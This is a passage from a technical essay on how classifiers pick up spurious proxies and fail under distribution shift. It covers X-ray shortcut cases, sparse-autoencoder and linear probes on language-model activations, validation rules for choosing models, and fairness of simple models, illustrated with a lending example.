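Untreated cases can be fatal, while treated ones are usually harmless, so the model performed worst on the cases where a correct diagnosis mattered most. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so this happened without a distribution shift. A hospital that used the model to screen untreated patients would have created a shift, and should have expected an AUC closer to 0.77 than 0.87.

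The difference in AUC does not by itself prove that the network used the drains, because the two groups of images may differ in other ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected, for instance, that the labels were more accurate for images with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence from two datasets. Its models assigned a higher probability to a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even in patients without a collapsed lung.

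In the second case, the proxy was the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital, with all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

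A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. All patients within one hospital have the same value of the proxy, so the proxy cannot help rank them. The AUC in Indiana was 0.815.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size and with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on test images from the two hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its AUC rose on the two hospitals' test images but not on Indiana's.

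The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUC in Indiana. Networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, but these differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A designer who rejected the combined network because of its large shift gap might have chosen a worse one.

In the third case, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) studied neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so any mark of the source predicted the diagnosis. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from elsewhere. They relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers.

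However, performance can fall for reasons other than a broken proxy. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney et al., 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original data to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. A shortcut could explain this drop, but so could changes in the patients or an unrepresentative split of the data. Shenouda and colleagues investigated the last possibility by re-splitting the training data 200 times.

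These cases show that proxies break in practice and that ordinary test scores can hide it, but not how often this happens. They are not a random sample of the classifiers in use, and researchers have more reason to publish a striking failure than a classifier that transfers without trouble. Zech and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, having found significantly worse performance at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. But their study covers only one diagnosis and three institutions, and the two comparisons without a significant drop both relied on Indiana's 39 cases.

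The cases are more useful as a guide to where to look for unreliable proxies. Drains appear after the diagnosis, while the hospital and COVID-19 proxies arose because researchers had pooled sources with very different rates of disease. A lender can check for both conditions before using a model by asking whether any input records a response to missed payments, such as a call from a debt collector, and whether its data combine regions with very different default rates.

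## Few-feature and many-feature classifiers built on language models

Many text classifiers are now small models that take the internal state of a language model as input. A lender could use one to identify messages from borrowers in financial difficulty. As the language model processes a message, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a classifier trained on these activations while the language model stays fixed. Researchers can use probes to compare classifiers that use few features directly with those that use many, because both kinds can start from the same activations.

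### Dense and sparse probes

A linear probe is a logistic regression on all the activations. If h₁ to h_d are the activations for one token,

P(difficulty) = σ(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, d is 2,304.

Keeping only a few activations would not give a few meaningful features, because each activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that translates the activations into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and then reconstructs the activations from the latents. Its training needs no labels. Many latents respond to a recognizable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. To build a sparse probe, one can compute for each latent z_i

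gap_i = | average of z_i over positive examples − average of z_i over negative examples |,

keep the k latents with the largest gaps, and fit

P(difficulty) = σ(sum over the k chosen latents of v_i z_i + c).

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the argument for a few well-chosen features to text, describing the hope that sparse probes would carry over better to new data than dense ones. A dense probe has enough weights to pick up many incidental patterns in its training data, whereas a probe that uses a few meaningful latents might capture only the concept itself.

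### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing spam to telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents of Gemma-2-9B, while logistic regression and four other standard methods, including XGBoost, used the raw activations. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC, first among the standard methods alone and then with sparse probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, a sparse probe had the best validation AUC in 14 tasks, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

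They had expected sparse probes to help more in difficult conditions. Under label noise and covariate shift, where validation data would be misleading, they compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain from adding them |
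| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts in eight tasks | Worse than logistic regression |

The shifts included translating the texts, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and using harder versions of grammar and logic tasks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent seemed to represent the concept itself, but it was a proxy that worked in one language. Its AUC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

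Kantamneni and colleagues then asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, so that they could drop those that seemed spurious. This raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help in a third. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last seemed to concern laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts (0.65). Its lead was tiny, but a designer who chose latents by their descriptions would have discarded it.

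A single latent can also be a shortcut that tracks a superficial property of the text. One latent that tracked text length identified news topics with an AUC of about 0.99. Another responded mainly to punctuation and separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. A dense probe, logistic regression on the raw activations, also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it did not avoid the shortcut.

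The best result for few-feature classifiers came from sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and both agreed with it more often than logistic regression did. But all three had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse where the labels were right. It reproduced fewer of the wrong labels partly because it fit all the labels less closely.

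Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early advantages for sparse probes kept disappearing as they improved the baselines. For example, sparse probes that could combine latents from every token in a text won 19.6% of comparisons against probes that read only the last token, but 8.7% against standard probes that could also read every token. A reader objected that even a perfect SAE might lose such tests, since some concepts may consist of many smaller ones and a probe with few latents cannot combine them all. This objection is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it also gives a reason not to rely on small feature sets.

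### Recognizing harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one shift in more detail. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognize harmful requests to a chat model. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new examples from the training distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents were almost perfect in distribution but clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

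Part of the reason was that the SAE lost information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by 0.0018 in distribution and by 0.048 out of distribution. A designer who looked only at the in-distribution results would therefore have thought the lost information was safe to discard.

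They also suggest that an SAE may represent spurious patterns just as clearly as the real signal, in which case choosing a few latents gives no protection against shortcuts. In their own data, for instance, one of the best latents detected question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

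Marks, who has also built classifiers with SAEs, argued in reply that such experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He thought a perfect SAE might not have changed the result. If he is right, the experiment is direct evidence against preferring few features. I think the evidence is weaker, because the sparse probes were limited both by using few features and by taking those features from an SAE that had lost useful information.

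Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which to exclude. He and his colleagues had done this for a classifier that inferred people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing examples in which gender and occupation were unrelated. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. This approach selects features by their meaning, as in deciding proxy by proxy, and does not require the classifier to use only a few.

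### Mixed and favourable results

Linear probes do not always transfer well either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to recognize whether a question was answerable from the accompanying passage. In distribution, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single latents about 80%. On other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. For example, the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, while a few of the latents did considerably better.

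Adding more latents improved accuracy on the original data but did not improve on the best single latent on the new data. Some latents worked well for the new kinds of question, but they were not the ones that looked best in training. A lender with data from only one environment could not have found them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that dense activation probes struggle with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

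Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a favourable result for SAEs. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, trained probes to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The training messages were synthetic for privacy reasons, but the final test used real ones. Probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations did.

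Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies: a larger shift, a smaller SAE, a task that classifies single tokens, and many messages in Japanese. The SAE probes did not have the advantage on English data alone. A separate language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another. The SAE probes' result also only weakly supports small feature sets, because the classifier received all 32,768 of the SAE's latents instead of a chosen few.

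Two studies from 2026 tested whether better sparse features would change the outcome. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated activations from known concepts and tested probes on new combinations of them. Suppose every borrower in the training data who mentions job loss or divorce also mentions illness. A probe for job loss may then rely on signs of illness and fail on a message about job loss and divorce but not illness.

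An SAE computes its latents in one step, with a fixed formula that it learned in training. The alternative, sparse coding, searches for the best latents for each new text by minimizing

½ × ‖h − Wz‖² + λ × sum of |z_i|,

where h is the list of activations, z the list of latents, and each column of W the direction that represents one concept. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second favours few active latents. With the true W, probes on these latents were about 97% accurate on new combinations. When the method had to learn W from data, they were 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes on the activations. With thousands of concepts the method no longer learned W well and fell behind the linear probes. SAE latents had no consistent advantage at any size.

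The right concepts can make a classifier more robust, but current methods have trouble finding them at scale. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so sparse coding's small lead does not measure robustness.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) transform the activations before extracting latents. They reported that their design beat both earlier SAEs and raw activations on one benchmark of few-feature probes. However, its gains were marginal on the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

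### Which of two features a classifier follows

A classifier with access to every signal must still resolve conflicts between them. In August 2026, researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to measure how classifiers do this. They trained classifiers on texts in which two features always agreed. For one pair of features, language and content, every text labeled X was code with Spanish wording and every text labeled Y was English prose. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code, so the two features pointed to different labels.

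They compared three methods. Fine-tuning trains the whole language model to answer X or Y. An averaged probe is a linear probe on the activations averaged over all the tokens in the text. An answer-position probe is a linear probe on the activations at the end of a prompt that asks for the label, just before the model would answer. To measure which feature a classifier follows, they used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

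D(language, code) = average over the two kinds of test text of ln[ P(label that fits the language) / P(label that fits the content) ].

A positive D means the classifier follows the language. In a hypothetical case where it gives Spanish prose a 99% probability of X and English code a 95% probability of Y, the log-odds are 4.6 and 2.9, so D is about 3.8. In the actual experiment, the fine-tuned model followed the language.

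With 37 features and 663 pairs, the researchers found that they could give each feature f a single number s_f, its feature strength, such that

D(f, g) ≈ s_f − s_g.

This resembles chess ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. The strengths depend on the method. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from the other pairs, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

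Language (Spanish or English) and the use of digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, although harmful advice was relatively stronger in a larger model. A classifier trained on lies that were all in Spanish would therefore probably learn to detect Spanish.

For the averaged probe, simple geometry explains most of the ranking. Suppose that a text's average activations are m + a + b if it is Spanish code and m − a − b if it is English prose, where the vector a represents language and b represents code. A simple linear probe uses the difference between the two classes, so its weights point along a + b. Spanish prose has average activations m + a − b, so relative to the midpoint m its score is proportional to

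(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The probe labels text by whichever feature changes the activations more. If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe labels the text by its language. The probe still puts weight on both features, unlike the networks whose simplicity bias made them ignore half of every image.

Designers can steer a classifier toward the weaker feature more easily with fine-tuning than with the averaged probe.

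| | Fine-tuning | Averaged probe |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the intended feature in the prompt | Usually moves the classifier toward it | Hardly any effect |
| Making the weaker feature more intense in the texts | Log-odds move toward it by 3.7 on average | Log-odds move toward it by 0.2 on average |

Fine-tuning's ranking of the features was closer to the answer-position probe's than to the averaged probe's. Fine-tuning was less predictable, though. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. The feature the model learned could also depend on which values occurred together. It learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones, but confidence when trained to separate confident, sad texts from hesitant, happy ones.

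None of these methods was a sparse probe, so the experiments do not show whether using fewer features would help. An AI system ran most of the experiments. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but was about 80% confident in the overall account.

Adding one of the two missing kinds of text to the training data, with labels that fit the weaker feature, made classifiers handle the other kind correctly in 69% of cases. This approach failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7. With smaller numbers of counterexamples, the result depended on how many there were, not on their share of the training data. A lender whose examples of financial difficulty all came from one country could therefore gain more from collecting examples in other countries than from changing the number of features.

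## Choosing a model family by its robustness in validation

Examples from other countries can help a lender choose a classifier as well as train one. A lender usually trains several candidates, such as a logistic regression, a tree ensemble and a neural network, and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which are cases with known outcomes held back from training. But it rarely has outcomes from the environment where it will use the model, because new borrowers take months or years to repay or default. It therefore has to choose a model family using what it can measure on the data it already has.

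### Models that tie in validation

Suppose that in every region the lender has data from, all iPhone owners use one email provider and all Android owners use another. A model that relies on phone type and a model that relies on email provider then make the same predictions for every applicant. Their validation scores are identical, and adding more applicants from the same regions would not change that. If Android owners in a new region use the provider that iPhone owners use elsewhere, the two models disagree about all of them, so at least one model is wrong about each of them.

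Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this problem underspecification. The training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally good models training will produce. They ran stress tests, which use altered or unusual cases, and found that models with nearly equal ordinary scores could differ substantially on them, even when the models differed only in the random numbers used in training.

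Accuracy on the line, the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift, appears across models that range from poor to excellent. The candidates left at the end of a search are usually all close to the top, so the correlation is little help in choosing among them. On Camelyon17, for example, models that tied at the training hospitals scored very differently at the new one.

### Four validation rules

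Four rules for choosing a model are common. They require different data and suit different shifts.

| Rule | What the developer maximizes | Data needed | Shift it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Accuracy on held-back cases from all training environments together | Cases from the training environments | The new environment resembles the training ones |
| Leave one environment out | Average accuracy on each training environment for a model trained on the others | Several environments, and a record of where each case came from | The new environment differs from the training ones about as much as they differ from one another |
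| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy | A group label for every validation case, and enough cases in each group | The mix of groups changes, but the cases within each group do not |
| Tuning on the test environment | Accuracy on cases from the new environment | Outcomes from the new environment | Any, but the data rarely exist in time |

The first three rules can each select a different model family. For example, a hypothetical lender has data from regions A, B and C, and 80% of its applicants live in cities.

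| | Logistic regression with two inputs | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban / rural accuracy | 82% / 77% | 90% / 75% | 86% / 80% |
| Average accuracy | 81.0% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on A / B / C when left out of training | 80% / 79% / 78% | 83% / 81% / 64% | 80% / 79% / 72% |
| Average with one region left out | 79.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 77% | 75% | 80% |

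A lender picks the tree ensemble if it selects by average accuracy, the logistic regression if it selects by accuracy on a region left out of training, and the neural network if it selects by worst-group accuracy.

The best model depends on what the next region is like. If it is like the present ones, the tree ensemble is best. If only the share r of rural applicants changes, the tree ensemble's accuracy is 90 − 15r and the neural network's is 86 − 6r, so the network does better when more than 44% of applicants are rural. If the next region is as unusual as C, the logistic regression is best. However, with only three environments, one unusual region can decide the result, and the case for the logistic regression rests entirely on C. Averaged over A and B alone, the tree ensemble scores 82% and the other two models score 79.5%.

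### How much the rule mattered in DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three of these rules, all except worst-group accuracy, on the seven image datasets of DomainBed. They used the rules to choose settings within each of nine training methods, not to choose between the methods. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total. When they tuned on the test environment, they evaluated each combination only once and did not allow early stopping, because a developer with unlimited access could train on that environment.

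| Rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best method's average | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Tuning on the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Under every rule, ordinary training (ERM) was within one point of the best method's average. The choice of rule made a larger difference, up to 5.1 points for ERM.

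Leaving one environment out did worst, which is surprising because it simulates a move to a new environment. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM would average 69.5% under the average-accuracy rule and 68.7% with one environment left out. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so once the researchers hold one out for the final test, leaving out another means training each trial model on a single environment, which can't show that the link between colour and label changes. The rule may work better for a lender with data from twenty regions.

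The last column shows that a method's published advantage can depend on how researchers chose its settings. IRM, which looks for features with a stable link to the label, beat ERM on Colored MNIST by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers tuned both methods on the test environment. Under the average-accuracy rule, it had no advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because every such rule depends on an assumption about the new environment that no one can confirm from the training data.

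### Tree ensembles against methods built for robustness

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) did compare different model families, in a much larger study of tabular data called *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They trained more than 340,000 configurations, each one type of model with one combination of settings, on eight datasets. The datasets had between 1,000 and about 500,000 rows and covered subjects including income, diabetes, credit risk, reoffending and students' grades. Two binary attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four subgroups.

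The 17 types of model were four tree ensembles, three standard baselines (logistic regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks), seven kinds of neural network trained for robustness, and three fairness methods combined with a tree ensemble. Most of the robust networks used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under an unfavourable reweighting of the training data. Group DRO, for example, minimizes

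max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Another version does not use the groups and minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average loss over the 100 applicants with the highest loss. A third version, χ² DRO, limits the reweighting by a different measure of distance from the original data.

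The results for ACS Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $56,000, are typical of the larger datasets. Each figure is the best result from any configuration.

| Type of model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (tree ensemble) | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Tree ensemble with fairness constraints in training | 82.3% | 79.6% |
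| Ordinary neural network | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Logistic regression | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| Group DRO | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Tree ensemble with a fairness correction after training | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| χ² DRO | 69.4% | 64.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 67.7% | 58.2% |

The tree ensembles had the best worst-group accuracy even though they were not trained to account for groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than Group DRO and χ² DRO on both measures. But a tree ensemble with fairness constraints reached 84.5% on Adult, an older income dataset, against 83.7% for the best unconstrained one. On COMPAS, a network that penalizes variation in its losses reached 72.9%, against 71.8%. Gardner and colleagues found that no other method's lead over the tree ensembles was statistically significant.

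Trees and robust networks differ in both model form and training objective, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The robust objectives require a model whose output changes smoothly with its weights, which rules out trees. But the table also includes an ordinary neural network with the same form as the Group DRO network. The ordinary network had slightly higher worst-group accuracy, so training for the worst group did not help, at least on this dataset. The margins between families were also small, with logistic regression only 1.3 points behind the best tree ensemble.

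Comparing methods by their best score favours those tried in more configurations, and the search covered 12,544 configurations of LightGBM but eight of logistic regression. This hardly matters on ACS Income, where XGBoost already had a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% with its default settings, but it matters a great deal on the German credit data, which leave only 100 applicants for testing. LightGBM's worst-group accuracy there was 60.0% with default settings and 84.2% at best, and part of that difference must be luck. A lender with a small dataset is unlikely to find the best configuration in advance.

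### Dependence on the selection metric

Gardner and colleagues also found that overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and model types. Selecting models by overall accuracy, which needs no group labels, therefore usually gave good worst-group accuracy as well. Accuracy, CVaR and fairness measures agreed much less with one another, so selecting for fairness can lead to a different model.

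When the researchers selected models by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly for χ² DRO and Group DRO but hardly changed for XGBoost. A model can have a good CVaR despite poor accuracy. Suppose one model assigns every applicant a 50% chance of default. Its logarithmic loss is 0.69 for every applicant, so its CVaR is also 0.69. A second model is right for 90% of applicants and always assigns its prediction a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. With α = 0.1, the worst-predicted tenth consists entirely of its mistakes, so its CVaR is 2.30. Selecting by CVaR would therefore favor the first model, even though it doesn't distinguish between applicants.

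Tree ensembles are therefore a sensible default for tabular data when a developer isn't sure which metric to trust. They also needed less computing time. The full search on ACS Income took one day on a CPU for XGBoost and 58 days on a GPU for χ² DRO. But the subgroups in these tests came from the same sources as the training data, so the study measures how well a model performs on existing groups, not how well it performs at a new hospital or in a later year. Tree ensembles were also among the weakest models when columns went missing.

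### Weighting the same validation data differently

Robust methods have settings that control how strongly they suppress a shortcut, so an unsuitable validation rule can switch the protection off. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its method, also called GRIT, uses pairs of images that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same car against two backgrounds.

1. Compute the internal features of both images in a pretrained network, and subtract one set from the other.
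2. Find the r directions in which these differences are largest across all pairs.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every image, then train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

An alternative, prediction consistency, keeps all the directions but penalizes the classifier for scoring the two images in a pair differently. Validation determines r for GRIT and the penalty strength for prediction consistency.

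The dataset, UrbanCars, contains pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Bai and colleagues selected models on the same 1,000 validation images, once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Images in which neither the background nor the object matches the car make up only 0.25% of the weighted average, so a 40-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the average by 0.1 points.

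The results below use 128 pairs with different backgrounds and 128 with different objects. The last two columns cover test images in which only the object is misleading.

| Method | Worst group, selected by worst group | Worst group, selected by weighted average | Misleading object, selected by worst group | Misleading object, selected by weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4% | 15.3% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
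| Prediction consistency | 68.3% | 29.9% | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| GRIT | 71.9% | 51.7% | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The methods keep their order on worst-group accuracy, but prediction consistency loses most of its advantage over ERM. Validation by the weighted average selected the weakest available penalty for prediction consistency in 12 of 15 cases and usually let GRIT train for 35 to 100 rounds, whereas validation by worst-group accuracy usually stopped GRIT within seven. The order of the three methods reverses completely on images with a misleading object.

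The weighting also changed which image pairs seemed worth collecting. When Bai and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy, GRIT did better with 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs (67.9%) than with 256 background pairs (56.7%) or 256 object pairs (43.8%). When they selected by the weighted average, the same mixture did worse (42.8%) than background pairs alone (49.3%) or object pairs alone (44.0%). A lender whose validation data mirror its current applicants is like a developer who selects by the weighted average, since unusual combinations of features hardly affect its validation scores.

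### When the worst group itself changes

Worst-group accuracy is also limited, because it doesn't measure how a model will perform if a group's future members differ from its present ones. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this on the hair-colour task of CelebA, in which blond men are the rare group. They trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. They selected all models by worst-group accuracy in validation.

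| Method | Original CelebA, worst group | Shifted CelebA, worst group | Shifted CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.5% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 91.3% |

PDE, which starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data, had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original data, but that accuracy fell 34.7 points under the shift. The drop barely affected average accuracy because the group is so small. A lender could have the same problem if its few rural applicants were all farmers and the rural applicants in the next region were mostly commuters.

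The damage depends on what changes within the group. On Waterbirds, the rare group is water birds on land backgrounds. When Jo and colleagues trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds, PDE fell only from 90.3% to 84.4%. With corrected labels, Group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7%. The original dataset labels three species of land bird as water birds, and with those labels Group DRO scored 90.6% before the shift, so it appeared to improve.

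Their own method prepares for such changes by minimizing

max over groups g of the average over cases in g of [ max of L(z′, y) over all z′ within distance ε/√n_g of z ],

where z is a case's internal features, L the loss, n_g the number of training cases in the group and ε a setting. The inner maximum lets an imaginary adversary move each case slightly in the direction that hurts most. The allowed distance is larger for small groups, ten times as large for a group of 100 as for one of 10,000, because a few examples show less of what the group can look like. The method still lost 18.3 points on CelebA, so it reduces the problem without removing it.

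### When there are many groups

With many groups, the lowest score may be low only by chance. Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on every group, and the lender has 30 validation cases per group. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 73% with four groups and about 60% with 144, even though the true accuracy is the same. If two such models are compared by their lowest scores, any difference is due to chance.

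In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with photographs they had redrawn in different visual styles. Each group combines one kind of subject with one style, so 12 subjects and 12 styles give 144 groups. They propose selecting models by top-M worst-group accuracy, which is the average accuracy over the M groups with the lowest accuracy. Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to one unusual group and includes other groups on which the model does almost as badly.

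Mussard and colleagues still judged the finished models by their accuracy on the worst group, so the comparison did not automatically favour their measure. They report that selecting by the average gave better worst-group accuracy when there were many groups. They also found that the number of groups changed the ranking of the training methods, though simple methods that balance the groups remained competitive. A ranking from Waterbirds, which has four groups, may therefore be a poor guide for a lender that tracks fifty groups.

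### Predicting the best method from the data

If no single method works best on every dataset, a developer might learn from past cases which method suits which kind of data. Samuel Bell and colleagues (2024) found that benchmarks for spurious correlations disagree substantially, so the best methods on one can do poorly on another. They suggest finding the benchmark most similar to the developer's task and using the method that worked best on it.

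Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, train a classifier to choose a method for a given dataset. Each training example is a dataset described by six numbers: its size, its number of input dimensions, the imbalance of its labels, the imbalance of a possibly spurious attribute, how often the label and the attribute agree, and how easily a model can pick up the attribute. They train models with five methods on each dataset and mark as suitable every method whose worst-group error is within five percentage points of the lowest. The classifier learns to predict these marks from the six numbers, so it can identify the most promising method for a new dataset before anyone has trained a model on it.

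To get enough examples, Jiang and Teney resampled CelebA into 720 small tasks with different mixtures of shifts. One task was to recognize whether a mouth is slightly open, with lipstick as the spurious attribute. They trained the selector on 80% of these tasks and tested it on the rest and on MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives average worst-group error, so lower is better.

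| Choice of method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always undersampling (the best single method) | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task, in hindsight | 44.9% | 36.4% |

Undersampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. The selector did better than always undersampling, and its advantage carried over to an unseen dataset. A decision-tree version did almost as well, and its recommendations are easy to read. Undersampling suits severe shifts when the dataset isn't too small. With few examples and a large shift, it is better to keep all the data and require a larger margin for the rare groups. For mild shifts, ERM or repeating examples from the rare groups is enough.

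The gain over undersampling is only one or two points. The selector can't do better than its best candidate, and on CelebA even the best choice in hindsight left a worst-group error of 44.9%, not much better than a coin toss. All five methods trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, so the selector chooses between training methods, not model families. It works only for two classes and one two-valued attribute. Jiang and Teney built its tasks by resampling and leave tests on natural shifts, such as those in WILDS, to future work. A lender choosing between trees and logistic regression would first need a large collection of past lending datasets with known outcomes after a shift.

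## Fairness of small models, and whether fairness survives a shift

Some lenders prefer a small model because people can check it for bias. Others train several models and keep the one with the smallest fairness gap in validation. Theoretical results give reason to doubt that small models are fair, and a large study of X-ray models found that a small fairness gap at one hospital often does not carry over to others.

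### What simplification costs a disadvantaged group

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) considers a decision-maker, such as a lender, who ranks applicants and accepts the top fraction. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D and has a true value f, here the probability of repaying. This value depends on the applicant's features but not on the group. The paper judges a ranking by its efficiency, the average value of the accepted applicants, and its equity, the share of them who come from D.

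A simple predictor sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Each cell fixes some features and lets the others vary, and at least one cell mixes applicants with different values. Dropping features produces such cells, and so does a short decision tree, because each leaf fixes only the features tested on the path to it.

The assumption about disadvantage is that whenever f(x) > f(x′) for two sets of features x and x′,

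(A applicants with x) / (D applicants with x) > (A applicants with x′) / (D applicants with x′).

Members of D therefore become relatively rarer with every step up in value. Under this assumption, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results:

- Every simple predictor has a replacement that does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.
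- If a simple predictor ignores group membership, adding group membership raises efficiency and lowers equity.

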